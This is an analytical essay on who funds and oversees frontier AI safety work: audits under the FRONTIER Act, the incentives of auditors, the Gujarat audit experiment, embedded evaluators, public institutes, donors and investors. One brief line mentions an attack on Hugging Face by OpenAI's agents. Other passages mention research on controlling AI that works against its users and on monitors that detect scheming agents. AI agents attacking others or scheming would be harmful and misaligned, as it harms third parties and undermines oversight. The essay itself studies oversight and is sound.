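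Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may pay its auditor but can't make the payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding to the Commerce Department, which would also license them. The GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. The registration fee covers only registration, so taxpayers would pay for the licensing, the reviews of reports and any emergency order to stop a model.

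The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill's unusual standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is easier to meet than the planner's condition described earlier, which requires more precaution whenever another dollar of it would prevent more than a dollar of harm. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and expected harm of $60 billion would pass, even if $1 billion of extra safeguards could halve that harm.

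Under the bill, a developer that broke the audit rules would owe up to $1 million per violation per day. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes. The bill also allows a court to order compliance, which would worry such a company more than the fine.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including third-party audits, so it would probably displace the Illinois requirement. Amodei opposes barring states in this way. In his November 2026 essay on legislation, published with the news of Anthropic's delayed training run, he argued that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he also thinks a company that obeys the rules should remain liable for harm it causes.

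Under the rest of the plan, as Mathur reports it, developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would then test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or sale. Embedded evaluators would check whether companies kept to their safety practices. Mathur doesn't mention who would pay for this work.

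In June 2026 Amodei had suggested the Federal Aviation Administration as the model for such an agency. But the FAA relies heavily on engineers employed by manufacturers. In 2020, a US House committee investigating the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes found that some of these engineers had not passed safety concerns on to the agency. A government that used the FAA as a model would have to decide whether to rely on company employees in the same way.

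### Do the rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to regulate. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas AI companies are arguing for rules in public, before an audience that already distrusts them.

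The rules' costs are a better test of whether they would protect Anthropic than the argument about motives. If the paperwork, testing and audit cost every covered developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.015 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and 2 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold in Illinois. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay nothing. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier, and these thresholds exempt them.

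The charge is therefore weak when applied to small firms, but stronger for challengers. A company that has grown just large enough to threaten the leaders pays 2 percent of its revenue, a share more than 130 times Anthropic's. Even that is unlikely to keep it out of a market in which computing costs billions. A company that only just met both of the FRONTIER Act's lower thresholds would have spent an average of $333 million a year on AI, so the $10 million would add 3 percent to that spending.

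Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help with capability research. The wait would apply to the leading developer first and give followers time to catch up, so it would protect Anthropic less than an expensive audit would. A follower that wanted to overtake the leader would then face the same wait.

Revenue thresholds can exempt dangerous models, because a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than on what people have paid for it. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend $5 billion on a frontier model and still escape the FRONTIER Act's audit because its revenue would be too low.

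### Why the auditor has a reason to be lenient

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks its auditor. A rule that payment can't depend on the findings removes the crudest incentive, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. An auditor interested only in money will report honestly if

d × V < c × Z

where V is the value of the client's future business, d is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing it, c is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and Z is what exposure would cost the auditor.

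Suppose the auditor's contract is worth $3 million a year for five more years, so V is $15 million, and a critical report raises the chance of dismissal by 60 percentage points. An honest critical report then costs the auditor $9 million on average. If one false report in ten is discovered, the penalty must exceed $90 million to outweigh that loss.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence, and with it every client, if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organisations would take the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also limits a verifier's own loss after a disaster to its business.

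### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required certain factories to have an annual environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233:

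- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain unless the auditors made them up. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more truthfully where the researchers assigned and paid them, so a difference in skill between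 firms can't explain the result.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' emissions vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk once the regulator could see their true readings.

In the formula, random assignment brings d close to zero, because a plant can't dismiss an auditor it didn't choose. The repeated measurements raise c, and the accuracy bonus adds a direct reward for honesty. The experiment introduced all these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. A government that copied only the central payment might get weaker results.

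AI audits are also harder to check than pollution measurements. An engineer can return to a plant and measure the same pollutant with the same instrument. But two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a difference between their reports doesn't prove that either was lenient. A second team can still check parts of an audit by rerunning the same tests, searching the same records for unreported incidents, or planting a known flaw to see whether the auditor finds it.

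### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September and compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. The main argument for a permanent presence, which Leicht gives in *send them in*, is that many serious risks arise from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), places audits on four assurance levels. Embedded evaluators move a company up these levels, which range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

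Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

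Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. thezvi thinks the same fear has kept companies from fully providing the employee-like access they promised.

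The money involved is small. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer, six evaluators cost $3 million a year, which Anthropic earned in about 23 minutes in the third quarter. The staff time it spends answering questions and reviewing redactions, along with some risk of leaks, probably explains the company's caution better than salaries do.

### Three ways to pay

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products. In fiscal year 2026 an application with clinical data costs about $4.7 million, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it can't take the application to another reviewer. The fees paid for more staff and made reviews faster.

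The fees also gave the industry influence over how the agency works, because the two sides negotiate performance targets, including deadlines, every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to need a serious safety warning or leave the market later. If AI developers funded a testing agency, they might ask for quick decisions in return, since a six-week delay can cost them far more than any fee.

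Bank supervision shows the risk of letting companies choose a regulator that depends on their fees. American banks pay for much of their own supervision, and some could once switch between federal agencies. Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied banks that state and federal supervisors examined in turn, and found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. A fee does little harm when a company can't choose which regulator to pay. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among licensed verifiers, which could give verifiers a reason to be lenient.

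Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns and pays evaluators, as in Gujarat, so that no evaluator depends on one client's goodwill. A levy of 0.01 percent of revenue would raise $6.7 million a year from Anthropic alone, enough to pay 13 evaluators at the assumed salary, and smaller companies would pay less.

Assigning evaluators from a pool requires enough of them, and frontier AI has few. If only one organisation can test for biological risks, a lottery will always pick it. Rotating evaluators between rivals also makes developers more nervous about their secrets. If developers appointed the fund's managers, the developers could collectively favour lenient evaluators, even though no company could do so alone.

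METR relies on donations. It has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which raises money from large donors, gave it about $17 million. If METR spent the money on nothing else, it could pay one evaluator at the assumed salary for 34 years, or cover the cost of the team at Anthropic for less than six.

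Other evaluators have different funders:

| Evaluator | Main source of money |
|---|---|
| METR | Donors |
| SecureBio | Mostly grants |
| Faculty, which Accenture owns | Clients |
| Irregular, a security-testing company | Clients that include AI developers, and $80 million from investors in 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers |

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a hard case because it is far too large to depend on fees from Anthropic for evaluations, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. In December 2025 it set up a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 employees to use Claude.

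An evaluator that refuses payment can still have an incentive to be lenient. METR needs access to unreleased models to do its work, and under a voluntary arrangement the company decides who gets it. An evaluator that published something embarrassing might lose that access, just as a paid auditor might lose a contract. Reuters reports that experts are worried about this because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A law could protect evaluators, whoever pays them, by giving them a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

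## Safety work paid for by governments, donors and investors

METR's evaluations depend on donors, and much other safety work also has no obvious buyer. A company will pay for a filter that protects its own product, but it has less reason to pay for basic research, independent tests, shared tools or the training of new researchers.

Basic research is prone to the free-riding described earlier, and it may take years and lead nowhere. OpenAI adds that developers have no comparative advantage over outsiders in many kinds of useful research. An outside team can spend three years on an unpopular idea without having to fit it into the next model.

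A developer can test its own model thoroughly, but convincing a sceptic would take an independent tester. The people a model might harm would value independent testing, but they are too many and too scattered to hire a tester together. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe partly through independent testing bodies, shared codes and public investment. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and runs the AI resilience programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

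A shared set of tests is most useful if every developer runs it, so charging for it defeats part of its purpose. Training is hard to sell because a company that spends a year training a safety researcher loses most of that investment if she joins a rival, although the field loses nothing.

### Public institutes

The UK AI Security Institute studies the risks of advanced AI for the British government and funds outside research on them. The UK science department, DSIT (2025), gives the institute's budget as £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year for the following four years (£240 million over that period).

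DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain the institute's current operations, though the models it has to examine are becoming more capable. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 percent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. Over the same period, DSIT's total research budget grows faster than inflation, and the budget of ARIA, which runs Safeguarded AI, more than doubles.

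The institute also gives grants. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, combines public money with contributions from companies and others. It had more than £27 million after OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

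The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, has far less money than the British institute. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million. A letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), puts it at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. The British institute's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's pledge, or roughly seven times CAISI's budget.

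CAISI tests commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyses leading Chinese models and assesses how fast AI is progressing. Its focus areas also include the spread of AI through the American economy and the adoption of American AI abroad (NIST, 2026). An agency that both tests and promotes AI might hesitate to publish a damaging test of an American model. The argument for combining the two jobs is that customers are more likely to adopt models that a competent agency has tested, but this holds only if the agency also publishes bad results.

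The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The extra $17 million would have to come from a smaller total, because the same request cuts NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. A House discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. More funding has support on both sides of the argument about regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026), and the think tank IFP compares the cost of closing the gap to the price of one F-35A fighter.

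The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a harder job because it enforces the law as well as studying models. Official figures describe its size mainly by number of staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that it employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, citing a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament. At an assumed €150,000 per person, salaries would cost €21 million a year for the whole office, including €6 million for the safety unit, before computing and outside contractors.

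In 2025, the European Commission proposed giving the EU AI Office new powers over certain AI systems and estimated that the work would need 38 additional staff and 15 people moved from other tasks, according to the financial statement published by the Council of the EU. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. More funding may not be enough to fill such posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has had difficulty recruiting, though its safety unit has attracted some leading researchers.

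### What donors have promised and paid

A headline figure for a donor's funding may be the amount pledged, granted, paid out or spent. The donor announces a pledge, then approves individual grants and pays them, often in instalments. The organisations that receive the money take months or years to spend it.

The largest known donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These figures exclude biosecurity, to which it has committed more than $150 million so far in 2026.

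These are commitments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Together they account for at least $138 million in commitments but will receive only about $58 million a year. The amount a fast-growing donor commits in a year can therefore be much larger than the amount of work it funds that year.

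Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it. A quick investigation will let through more weak projects than a slow one. The donor defends its speed by arguing that powerful AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire, so money now is worth more than the same amount in two years.

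The same donor pays for AI work that isn't technical safety research. *Request for Proposals* describes the donor's governance grants for policy, law and strategy, which are typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. The donor also expected to give $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). A total of all grants that mention AI would therefore overstate funding for safety research.

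That mistake would be larger with the OpenAI Foundation. It has committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, but Euronews (2025) reported that the foundation hadn't said how quickly it would give the money away. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years, or longer since some of the $1 billion is for jobs and community programmes.

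By June, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The grants cover model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba does not say how much each area will get. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 0.13 percent of the $25 billion.

Little of the foundation's earlier giving was for safety research. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, gives totals of $7.6 million for 2024 and about $41 million for 2025. It also says the foundation approved $1 billion over eight months and had paid out several hundred million, but those two figures need confirmation. The 2025 total can be checked against the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, which records $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations that December. That leaves almost nothing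 for anything else. The foundation gave another $50 million to 163 such organisations in October 2026 (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The grants may help people use AI well, but they don't pay for testing models or making them safer.

Smaller donors matter most to people who are just starting out. One fund in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Other donors pay for persuasion, as when Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and media work on AI safety. Safety groups and individual donors have also spent $48 million on US election campaigns, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), but that is advocacy rather than safety work.

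Coefficient Giving turns down some good proposals, but it says its growth is limited mostly by a shortage of its own staff. It also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. This suggests that the field can use more money, though a funder has reasons to sound optimistic about its field. The shortage of people also suggests that training should get a large share of the next increase in funding.

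### Companies' grants to outsiders

AI companies also fund researchers they don't employ. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and support its AI Safety Fund along with several philanthropies. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the fund's size as more than $10 million since late 2023. More than 100 teams applied for the latest round, which gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, including monitors that detect scheming AI agents and tests of biological risk.

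The fund is tiny compared with its sponsors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone earned $10 million about every 80 minutes. The fund's advantage is that no single company decides what to study, because four rivals and several foundations pool their money. But the industry's own body took over management of the fund from a non-profit, the Meridian Institute, after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

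A company can also use a contract to limit its influence over the research it funds. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and children, and the researchers keep control of their conclusions and publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Such terms protect the findings, but the company still chooses which questions to fund, and a team that hopes for another grant may avoid questions that are awkward for the company.

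### Why investors back companies that promise safe AI

Far larger sums have gone to companies that promise to build safe AI. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported value of $32 billion, according to Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. The chip maker Nvidia then invested $5 billion, bringing the company's reported total funding to $8 billion. The company says its only goal and product is a safe superintelligence, where superintelligence means an AI system that surpasses people across most intellectual tasks.

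Investors don't need to care about the public benefit to find this attractive. Ignoring later share sales and the wait for a return, an investor breaks even on average if

p × V₁ = V₀

where V₀ is the company's value when the investor buys, V₁ is its value if it succeeds, and p is the chance of success. Failure here means that the shares become worthless. At a V₀ of $32 billion, Safe Superintelligence needs only about a 2.5 percent chance of becoming as valuable as Anthropic, at $1.3 trillion. An investor who wants 20 percent a year for five years needs a chance of about 6 percent. Sutskever's reputation may persuade some investors that the odds are better than that. Nvidia may have a further motive, since AI developers buy its chips.

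Safety work could raise investors' returns if customers and governments come to trust only systems with strong evidence of safety. It may also attract researchers who would refuse to work elsewhere. Private capital frees the founders from product deadlines. OpenAI reportedly refused Sutskever's team computing power it had asked for, but at his own company he can decide how much goes to safety.

The $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised can't be counted as safety spending, because the company may not have spent most of it and also aims to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It doesn't appear to have published how it divides its budget. If it devoted 6 percent to safety, the share of its R&D compute that Anthropic devotes to safety, the amount would be about $0.5 billion. If it devoted half, the amount would be $4 billion. Anthropic's investors also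 backed a company that promises safety, so a count that included all of Safe Superintelligence's capital would have to include the $81 billion Anthropic recently raised.

Singh cites a report in *The Economist* that 29 new AI research companies had raised $23 billion and that fewer than 35 percent of them had released a commercial product. Investors in the rest will eventually want one, and a company that has promised never to rush may then face the same pressure to release quickly as its competitors.

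The main sums aren't comparable enough to add up. Some are budgets, some are promises and one is capital for a business.

| Payer | Amount | Period | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taxpayers | £66 million budgeted | 2025/26 | AI Security Institute | DSIT |
| UK taxpayers | £240 million planned | Four years to 2029/30 | Maintaining the institute's operations | DSIT |
| US taxpayers | $11 million | Fiscal year 2026 | CAISI's testing, standards and promotion of American AI | Gates and Szakal |
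| US taxpayers | $28 million requested | Fiscal year 2027 | Expansion of CAISI | Gates and Szakal |
| EU taxpayers | Over 140 staff | 2026 | AI Office, including over 40 staff in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | 2025 | Technical safety, security and growth of the field | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in commitments | 2026 | The same | Coefficient Giving |
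| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | No end date given | Health research and AI resilience | Euronews |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in grants being finalised | June 2026 | AI resilience, including model safety | Zaremba |
| Four AI companies and several philanthropies | Over $10 million | Since late 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum |
| OpenAI, Microsoft, the UK government and others | Over £27 million, partly pledged | Several rounds of grants | Alignment Project | UK government |
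| Investors in Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion reported | June 2024 to October 2026 | Building a safe superintelligence, including capability work | Singh |

### When the money comes from the industry

The OpenAI Foundation held assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly shares in OpenAI, according to 理财随手记. A 1 percent fall in the company's value could cost the foundation up to $1.7 billion, about 13 times its planned resilience grants. The foundation might therefore hesitate to fund research that could lead a government to stop OpenAI's next model.

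In the foundation's defence, it couldn't give at all without the shares. Its wealth also grows with the industry, so more money becomes available for safety as AI companies become more powerful. But an accident that destroyed confidence in AI would shrink the foundation's assets just when the public most needed independent research. The foundation could reduce both problems by selling some of its shares and giving the proceeds to a research endowment that it didn't control.

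Curi reports that Coefficient Giving has close ties to many senior people in AI companies, especially at Anthropic. More funding with ties to AI companies may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a possible $40 billion a year to two stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donors but doesn't know how much they will give or when. If those donors keep their shares in AI companies, any research they fund that hurts those companies will also hurt them financially.

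Donors whose money comes from AI may also understand the danger better than other donors, and some have cared about it for years. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which shows that an organisation with this funding can examine a leading developer. But it is weak evidence that such an organisation would examine Anthropic as willingly, because OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. It would be better evidence if a grantee published a harsh report on Anthropic and its grant was then renewed.

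Public institutes can depend on companies too. The British and American institutes have largely needed developers' permission to examine models before release. Companies may share more with an agency that can't punish them, and voluntary access let both institutes start work before legislators had agreed on a law. But a company can withdraw its cooperation. The EU AI Office now depends less on voluntary cooperation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* sets out the Office's new role in enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, developers of these models have had to answer the Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models.

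The institute that runs the Alignment Project also studies the risks of models like OpenAI's, and OpenAI provides about a fifth of the project's money. OpenAI says its contribution won't affect which projects the institute chooses, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Because the money goes to outside researchers, the arrangement is easier to defend than if OpenAI were helping to pay the institute's testers. IFP has suggested a foundation to support NIST through industry partnerships. Such a foundation would raise the same question about independence in the United States.

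A grant can also spare a company a cost. If a donor gives G, and the company would otherwise have paid for a share κ of the same work, the new safety work is worth only

(1 − κ) × G

Suppose a donor spends $10 million on a tool for monitoring AI agents, and developers would otherwise have spent $4 million on something similar. The donation adds $6 million of safety work and saves the developers $4 million, which they can spend on capability. Firms in Tsoy's model likewise spend less on safety themselves when their supplier does more safety training.

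κ should be low for independent tests, since no developer can supply them for itself, and for basic research that a company wouldn't have started. It is probably higher for monitoring tools and security. Even there, a donor can insist on publication, so that the public gets a tool anyone can inspect instead of one that a company keeps secret. Donors could also ask large developers to match the grant.

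Grants may draw staff away from AI companies. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries, and it looks for founders of new safety projects among the staff of frontier AI companies. A researcher who leaves a developer's safety team is freer to publish and criticise, but the developer loses someone who could change a model before its release. Whether the move helps depends on how quickly the company replaces her. If she leaves a capability team instead, she adds to the number of people working on safety without weakening the developer's safety team.
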